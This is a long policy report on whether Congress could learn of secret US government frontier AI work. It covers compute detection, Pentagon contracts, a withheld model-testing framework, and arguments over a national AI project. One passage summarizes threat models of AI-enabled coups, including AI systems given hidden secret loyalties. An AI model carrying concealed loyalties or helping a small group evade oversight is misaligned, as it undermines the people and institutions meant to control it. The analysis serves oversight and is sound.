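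The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal the technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public, even if the danger was legal. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

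| | Intelligence whistleblower laws | California's 2025 law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |
| Who can use it | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees and contractors of AI companies, including former ones |
| Main subjects | Abuse, illegality, waste and danger in intelligence work | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and neglected dangers |
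| Secure procedure for classified complaints | Yes | No | No |

The federal bill would protect a whistleblower's job, but it would probably not legalize describing a secret program to a member of Congress without access to it. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules on safety plans, incident reports and outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

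## Whether a frontier AI project is too large to hide

If a secret AI project were too large to hide, Congress would depend less on insiders to learn about it. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues roughly this. When finished, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will use about as much electricity as Seattle and cover more land than 450 soccer fields. Building it will take a few thousand construction workers and $32 billion for buildings and equipment. The paper calls the common analogy between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret.

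But Groves hid the purpose of the Hanford plant, not its existence. Officials today would have better cover, because companies are building large data centers all over the country, while nobody in 1944 was making plutonium for profit. A secret project's size would expose it only if someone could tell it apart from a commercial one.

### Fifteen billion dollars a year

SpaceX's public prospectus disclosed that Anthropic is paying the company $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for compute through May 2029, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*. Anthropic paid less in May and June 2026, while SpaceX was bringing the capacity online. The contract gives Anthropic full use of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

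| Comparison | Amount | $15 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence appropriations, fiscal 2026 (totals released on 30 October 2026) | $109.0 billion | 13.8% |
| Rise in the military intelligence request for fiscal 2027 | $16.4 billion | 91% |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 2.1% |
| Federal spending in a year | About $7 trillion | 0.2% |

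The figure for the four technology companies is Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending at 0.4 percent of GDP. The federal government was then spending more than 40 percent of GDP, so the project took about 1 percent of the budget in its most expensive year. A $15 billion contract today would take about a fifth of that share, so officials would have a much smaller part of the budget to hide than Groves did.

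A project on the full scale of the wartime Manhattan Project would be harder to hide. Berg and Ho calculate that the same share of GDP, 0.4 percent, is now about $122 billion, more than the United States spends on all its declared intelligence work. Officials could not put that under an existing budget heading without a huge increase in its total or deep cuts elsewhere.

Even $15 billion would be conspicuous in the intelligence budget, whose published total has not changed by more than $8 billion in any year since 2023. Legislators and reporters would see the jump, though not the reason for it. The unexplained rise in the 2027 request for military intelligence is about that size. Nothing suggests that the money is for a secret AI laboratory, but the published figure can't rule one out. The same sum would be easy to miss in the Pentagon's whole budget of roughly $1 trillion.

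Investors in the company selling the compute might notice a secret project before Congress did. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.469 billion in one quarter, and its compute contract with Anthropic is worth $3.75 billion a quarter. If the customer had been an intelligence agency, SpaceX would have had to leave classified details out of its prospectus, but investors would still have asked who was paying. An agency could avoid that question by having an AI company rent the capacity and set some aside for secret work, because one AI company paying another for compute looks normal.

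### Electricity and buildings

The local utility is the first to see how much electricity a data center uses. Memphis Light, Gas and Water published a map of the substations for Colossus 1, the data center xAI built in Memphis, and announced in May 2025 that the site was drawing 150 megawatts and had requested 150 more. Photographs from a flight over the site that spring showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the site to test what outsiders can learn from satellite images.

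AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units and fans to estimate the building's power use. For Colossus 1, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Analysts can also use images to check developers' claims. The developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

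In both cases the analysts knew where to look. According to the federation's study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes starting searches with news reports, images and earlier research, then checking permits and company disclosures.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site must be for outsiders to be unable to tell it from other buildings. They measure sites in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into 2,000 square meters, but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site stands out from above. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital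 or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection rests on a single test. Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. Deliberate concealment, however, makes detection harder. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

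Electricity records would likewise show a utility that it had a big, steady customer, but not what the customer's computers were doing. A data center uses power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts.

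A government can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a government might be able to generate substantial power covertly. Heat would still be a problem, because large sites have distinctive thermal signatures that aircraft and satellites can detect (Scher and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

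All these methods find data centers, but a legislator would also need to know who was using them. Epoch concedes that outsiders often don't know who is using the compute inside a finished building. An agency could rent space in a commercial data center and keep its project hidden even though the building was visible.

### Tracing the chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, which keep sales records. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit would still allow a cluster much larger than Colossus 1, which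 has about 200,000 chips.

Chips can also have known owners but unknown locations. The large sites that Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. A separate Epoch dataset on computing clusters covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's total in early 2025. Its coverage ranged from 43 percent for Meta to zero for Apple, and was especially poor for China (Epoch AI's *Coverage*).

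Large numbers of chips can escape official control through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, though the wide range suggests how little can be determined from the records.

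The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to search for them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They would find the giant sites with satellite images and the rest through manufacturers' customer records. But the 1.5 percent they missed, out of 20.2 million, would be about 300,000 chips, more than Colossus 1 contains. The group calculates that a country would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage with that many. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it still has "substantial uncertainty" about its modeling of covert projects.

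These researchers are mostly asking how one government could catch another with the help of inspectors and cooperative manufacturers. For example, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asking the suppliers of other specialized data center parts for their records and inspecting buildings for hidden rooms. An American senator looking for an American project has no such records or inspections unless a committee demands them. Even then, Nvidia's records might show only that Amazon had bought the chips, not that an agency was renting them.

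### Missing experts

A secret project can be easier to detect from the people who leave their usual work than from the buildings they go to. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and nothing else on fission from the leading American and British researchers, although the journals had been full of papers on the subject two years earlier. He later warned Stalin about the Allied bomb.

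Georgy Flyorov's warning to Stalin was right, but it probably had less effect than the story suggests, because Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain. Flyorov also had unusually good evidence, because fission was a small field whose members normally published everything, and it was easy to notice when they stopped.

AI researchers at the leading companies are already fairly quiet. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model in 2023. A foreign analyst or reporter who saw no papers from a company's best team would probably assume that the company was protecting trade secrets. If 50 well-known researchers left for an unnamed employer in the same month, rivals and recruiters would talk, but they might guess that the group was starting a company.

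Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of eight proposals for checking AI agreements included monitoring where researchers work. They do not test this method separately from spies, whistleblowers and other sources of information, so they give no figure for how often it would succeed. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources such as spies and whistleblowers as highly feasible and think governments could have them ready in less than a year. But a smaller project employs fewer people who might talk, and if an agency hires a company to do the work, the researchers do not have to change employers.

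### Building, adapting and running a model

Whether a secret AI project is too large to hide depends on its size, which could range from a few racks of computers to a new laboratory. The estimates below all use the price in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. If the contract covers only the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1, Anthropic is paying $75,000 per chip each year. At Abilene's cost, building and equipping a 300-megawatt site would take $8 billion to $10 billion, less than one year's payments. Either the contract covers more than Colossus 1 or SpaceX is charging a premium for capacity that is ready now. The costs below are therefore probably too high, which favors the view that a project's size would expose it.

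| Task | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cost at $75,000 per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a new frontier laboratory | 200,000 to 500,000 | 300 to 650 megawatts | $15 billion to $37.5 billion a year |
| Adapting a company's model for secret use | 1,000 to 10,000 for three months | 1 to 10 megawatts | $19 million to $190 million |
| Running the adapted model | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 megawatt | $7.5 million to $75 million a year |

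A new laboratory would need to be somewhere between the size of Colossus 1 and about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is what the largest training run would need by late 2027, based on Epoch's estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 and that the compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year. A laboratory sized for 2025 that took two years to build would therefore be too small when it opened. The project would also need researchers whom existing companies pay very well to stay. Someone would notice a project like this, and officials could at best disguise its purpose.

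The chip numbers for the other two tasks are assumptions. To adapt a model, an agency takes one that a company has already paid to train and trains it further on secret documents or for particular jobs. Running the result for a few thousand analysts might take between two and fourteen of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would fit in a room of an existing data center. The yearly cost is small enough to be hidden by rounding in the CIA's and the Pentagon's published totals. The site would be well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, and most of the people involved would keep the same employer and desk.

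This estimate for running a model assumes people are asking it questions. If an agency wanted hundreds of thousands of copies working around the clock, for example to search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks, it could need as many chips as an AI laboratory. The project's size would again make it harder to hide, although the agency could still rent the chips.

A government could also pay a company to reserve part of its commercial capacity for secret research. Five percent of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would cover about 10,000 chips and cost $750 million a year, less than 1 percent of the intelligence budget. The utility would see no change in demand, and Nvidia would not sell any extra chips. The Memphis site would still train commercial models, so anyone who asked what it was for would get a true but incomplete answer, as they would have in 1944 if they had asked about "Expediting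 Production".

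## What Congress could see of government work with frontier AI in 2026

As of December 2026, there was no public evidence of a secret government-run frontier AI laboratory in the United States. But the government was using private developers' models on its classified networks, and its rules for examining new models before release, in place since August, were unpublished. Most members of Congress learned about this work as the public did, from announcements, news reports and lawsuits.

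### What the law makes officials tell Congress

Suppose the government wants a model that can find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. It could build its own laboratory, pay a company to do the work under a classified contract, or set secret rules for testing such models when companies develop them commercially.

Officials would have to tell Congress the most about a government laboratory. Congress would have to appropriate the billions it cost, even if the figure appeared only in a classified annex. If the Pentagon ran the laboratory as a special access program, it would have to notify the defense committees 30 days before starting the program, though the defense secretary could limit later reports to twelve of the committees' leaders. An intelligence agency would have to keep the two intelligence committees informed. None of these rules requires officials to inform the Senate Commerce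 Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI.

Congress would hear much less about a classified contract. Agencies generally don't have to report each one, and a $200 million contract fits easily inside a larger budget line that the committees have already approved. Special access rules would apply only if the Pentagon chose that level of secrecy, and an intelligence agency would have to tell the intelligence committees only if the work counted as a significant activity.

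Secret testing rules might not have to go to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to both chambers before they take effect, but officials could argue that a framework companies join voluntarily is not a rule. A committee can still request or subpoena the text if it knows the text exists.

Congress has also begun to require reports on AI itself. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the most advanced AI systems and to report to the defense committees by 31 January 2027. The previous year's act requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. Neither report would necessarily cover a contract to run a model for intelligence analysts, because intelligence agencies mostly fall under the older duty to keep the intelligence committees informed.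 Congress had not finished the 2027 defense bill by 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to use the bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China, which would give Congress little information about the government's own use of AI.

### Models on the Pentagon's classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Pentagon had announced agreements with "seven other" companies, possibly leaving out one whose agreement was already known.

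Anthropic was not on the list, although it says it was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, in June 2024. By the time the company and the government fell out, agencies had reportedly used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The companies' names and the contract ceilings are public, but the public records are incomplete. According to the Congressional Research Service, USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, listed only one contract with Anthropic, for $18,960 with the State Department. It omitted the company's Pentagon contract, which had a ceiling more than 10,000 times larger. This was probably not an attempt to hide the contract, since the Pentagon had announced it, but a member of Congress who relied on the database would have badly underestimated the company's government work.

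Congress learned more about the terms of the Pentagon's use of Claude because Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not think current models were reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the label under one law and blocked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that other contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon under the other law in September, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems unless a court intervenes again.

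According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin noted in her ruling that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to supply its technology, days before he called the company a risk. The government had also continued to discuss sensitive work involving Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing them. These details became public because Anthropic went to court, which the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms have had no reason to do.

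Lin also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models installed in national security systems. The finding weakened the government's claim that the company might sabotage them, but it may also mean the company can't see everything officials do with its model. If so, a committee that questioned Anthropic's engineers could learn how the model works without learning what the Pentagon uses it for.

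Under the May agreements, companies provide their models for "lawful operational use". If a contract sets no other limit, the limit depends on how the government's lawyers interpret the law, and those interpretations can be secret too. Legislators had this problem with the NSA's Stellar Wind program.

In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November on Trump's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They wanted to know about the vendor contracts, the security controls and past incidents involving the chatbots. In their letter they cited an American strike on an Iranian elementary school and a near miss with a misidentified ship as misuses of AI. As members of the minority,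 they could not compel a briefing.

### The unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. Officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part give the government exclusive access to these models for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" also get early access. The order is public, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief from a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the framework, points out that the order calls for classifying only the method of deciding which models are covered.

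Ten days later the Commerce Department, without relying on a voluntary system, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Protect Democracy says the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. Meanwhile, without any public order, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to customers the government had vetted.

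Several lawmakers said that week that they were shocked and had not yet been formally briefed on the export order, according to Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). This is weak evidence, since it is an unsigned copy of a news story on a blog, but the account is plausible because the company had to obey the order within ninety minutes, which left little time to tell Congress first.

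The White House finished the framework by the start of August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but the White House would not say what the final version contained. The headline and summary of Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*, describe the framework as unclassified and the benchmarks and thresholds as classified. A White House spokesperson defended withholding the framework, saying the administration would not broadcast things to everyone merely because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

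The government has a reasonable case for hiding the tests. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a list of dangerous abilities might help an enemy build them. These reasons are weaker grounds for hiding who gets early access or the legal basis for the system.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive. A legislator can't tell whether other companies submitted models or what the reviewers found.

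It is hard to establish what Congress was shown. In August, lawmakers criticized the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that there was "no oversight from Congress". The group's lawsuit gives it an interest in saying so, and officials could have briefed a few committee leaders in confidence without the group knowing, though most members would still have known no more than the group's lawyers.

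### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies involved. It sued four government bodies on 1 September. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix weaknesses in software. Legal protections for companies that share such information were due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress renewed them, so the group argued that legislators needed to see the terms before deciding.

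In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government nevertheless refused to release anything, a decision confirmed by The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of what it held back, which came to 60 pages:

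- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it as national security information, under a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as privileged advice.
- A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It is also privileged, the government says.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

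The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either someone classified the framework after it was finished or the unclassified document contains classified passages. In the second case, the government could normally release the rest, but it says that no part can be separated. Its letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't exactly match the definition of any of the three classification levels but is closest to that of Top Secret.

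As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. A judge may order some of the pages released or may accept the government's reasons, as judges often do in national security cases.

| Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the ceilings of the 2025 contracts | Public |
| What agencies do with the models on those networks | Mostly classified |
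| Executive Order 14409 | Public |
| Tests and thresholds for deciding which models the framework covers | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished; officials called it unclassified in August and claimed a national security exemption in October |
| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished; the government claims both national security and business confidentiality |
| Results of reviews | Unpublished, with no duty to release them |

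A congressional committee could still demand the seven pages that Protect Democracy did not get, because the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives officials no authority to withhold information from Congress. Officials might claim executive privilege, but they could not rely on the act's exemptions. They would probably treat an individual member without a committee's backing much like any other citizen who asked.

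### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists AI companies, religious organizations and consumers among the groups the task force will consult, but not Congress.

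Choosing Clayton has mixed effects on oversight. As director of national intelligence, he must keep the intelligence committees informed, and senators can summon him to hearings. But the task force advises the president, and officials claimed executive privilege for material close to the president in the disputes over the Ukraine and Gabbard complaints. Clayton could answer questions about the agencies he oversees and still decline to discuss his advice to Trump on AI.

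A month later the Associated Press reported a similar change at the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center is supposed to be independent, and its staff formally belong to a department that answers to the commerce committees. An informal reporting line makes it harder for those committees to find out who decided what. If a White House office told the center to drop a test, the department's records might not show it.

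### New majorities and an order to contractors

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be.

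They have not agreed on who should do the work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, would not rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would take subjects away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. When an AI system fails, a new bipartisan House caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to work out what happened and tell Congress. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on those contacts being willing to talk.

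The election changes less for secret programs than it might seem. The senior Democrats on the defense and intelligence committees were already entitled to committee leaders' briefings. In January most of them will gain the power to schedule hearings and issue subpoenas, and the bills that fund the programs will start from their drafts. Even a chairman friendly to the administration can get useful records. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. But chip exports were already publicly controversial, and Mast knew what to ask for.

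On 20 November, the day after that release, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must withhold from Congress any communications that officials consider privileged. A company that refuses could lose its contracts or be barred from future ones, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

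Earlier that week, White House counsel Will Scharf had told agencies to get approval from his office and the legislative affairs office before agreeing to appear before Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026)). The White House says some congressional leaders have tried to get around executive privilege by "harassing private companies". Raskin called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful".

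The order applies to tens of thousands of businesses, including the AI developers with Pentagon contracts. If a House committee asks one of them how its model performed on a classified network, the company must notify the White House before answering, and the White House may tell it to withhold its correspondence with the Pentagon. The committee can threaten the company with contempt of Congress for obeying, but the company risks its government contracts if it answers fully. The administration has shown with Anthropic that it is willing to cut a company off.

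A court may decide that the president can't use contracting rules in this way. Until then, the order matters most for classified contracts, where the company is often the only source outside the executive branch that could tell a committee what its model did. It matters less for a company that gets little of its revenue from the government. A developer earning tens of billions of dollars a year could afford to lose a $200 million contract, though it might hesitate to anger officials who can also restrict its exports.

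## Arguments over a secret AI project and proposals to keep legislators informed

The AI developers affected by Trump's November order are still private companies that sell most of their work openly. Some writers want the government to take charge of the most advanced models and guard them as it guards nuclear weapons. Their critics think such a project would be dangerous, partly because few outsiders could see what it was doing.

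### The case for a closely held project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a secret AI project in "The Project," part IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would control the effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading companies to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

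Aschenbrenner's main worry is theft. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks a private company probably can't keep its weights from Chinese intelligence, because that would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection that only the government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

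Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A national project could pool the country's scientists and chips, then use some of its lead to work on safety, while competing companies might not dare to slow down. He imagines a project whose safety tests give ambiguous results just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights. Someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and he wants that person to answer to the government rather than a company's board. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons, to persuade officials that they have to take over.

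In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. In its *Recommendations*, the commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains.

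Neither proposal would hide the project from Congress. The commission asked Congress to create it, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He notes in a footnote that Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". His arguments support keeping model weights and research methods secret, which legislators don't need in order to vote.

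The weakest part of the case for a government AI project is the assumption that the government would do better than the companies. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and Groves's security system did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the comparison with the bomb. If AI is an ingredient that thousands of businesses use in their products, the government can keep particular military products secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies look more like that arrangement than a merged national laboratory.

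### The case against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. The research group's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Competing developers have the skill and the motive to expose each other's mistakes. If one company releases a model with a dangerous flaw, a rival's researchers can find it, publish it and win customers. A single project would have no such rival. It might also be no safer from spies. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more attractive target, and China might attack sooner or start its own national project.

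Forethought assumes that the government could protect several companies at once, though it concedes that its researchers aren't security experts. If only one site can be made secure, its argument is much weaker. The argument also concerns the number of projects rather than their secrecy, since a single project could publish its safety tests and five companies could each run a hidden project.

A related danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give a system secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few officials could keep the best systems for planning, weapons design or hacking to themselves. Coups today need soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to take part. The argument depends on AI that can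 replace enough of these people and surpass top human experts in those three fields. If such systems exist, secrecy makes exclusive access much easier to keep, because legislators can't object to a capability they don't know about.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, even if two premises of the case for racing are true. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the model's weights instead, the United States would lose its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would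 make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Secrecy could prevent an attack, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that the project would stay secret, since a rival could watch electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. They also think a successful American project could destroy American democracy. The few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and they would have built it quickly and in secret, without public input.

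They therefore want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. They argue that each country would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their description, a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the United States believes China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The United States should hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9, which requires only weak trust in China.

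That result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2 points. If it were worth 9, the United States would need to think China was more likely than not to hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Aschenbrenner, who expects the winner to have complete dominance, would presumably choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman reply that the risks of war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy make even winning undesirable, but nobody can measure those risks well. A secret project would also weaken the trust their agreement needs, because neither country could be sure what the other was doing.

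They concede that their agreement could cover only superintelligence, because civilian and military uses of ordinary AI are too hard to tell apart. Better algorithms or training spread over many sites could also make a project easier to hide.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a president launches it, whereas a released AI model does harm later, when some of its many users misuse it. But she thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about individual power, because an American president alone can order a nuclear launch and the heads of a few AI companies have similar individual control over releasing models.

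Supporters and opponents of a secret project can both use her argument. Aschenbrenner also fears leaving such decisions to chief executives, and a secret project would avoid public release. But moving the work into the government would put it under the president, and polling Gibbons cites shows that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, which they could not do for a model they didn't know existed.

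### The double black box

Even legislators who know about a secret AI program may struggle to judge it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, calls this problem a double black box. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she explains that secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. AI adds a second barrier, because users and even programmers often can't tell how a system reached its recommendation.

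Suppose a U.S. intelligence agency uses a secret model to choose foreign computer networks to disable, and one of them turns out to serve a hospital. The public doesn't know that the United States was responsible. Officials have told a senator, but they can't tell her why the model picked that network.

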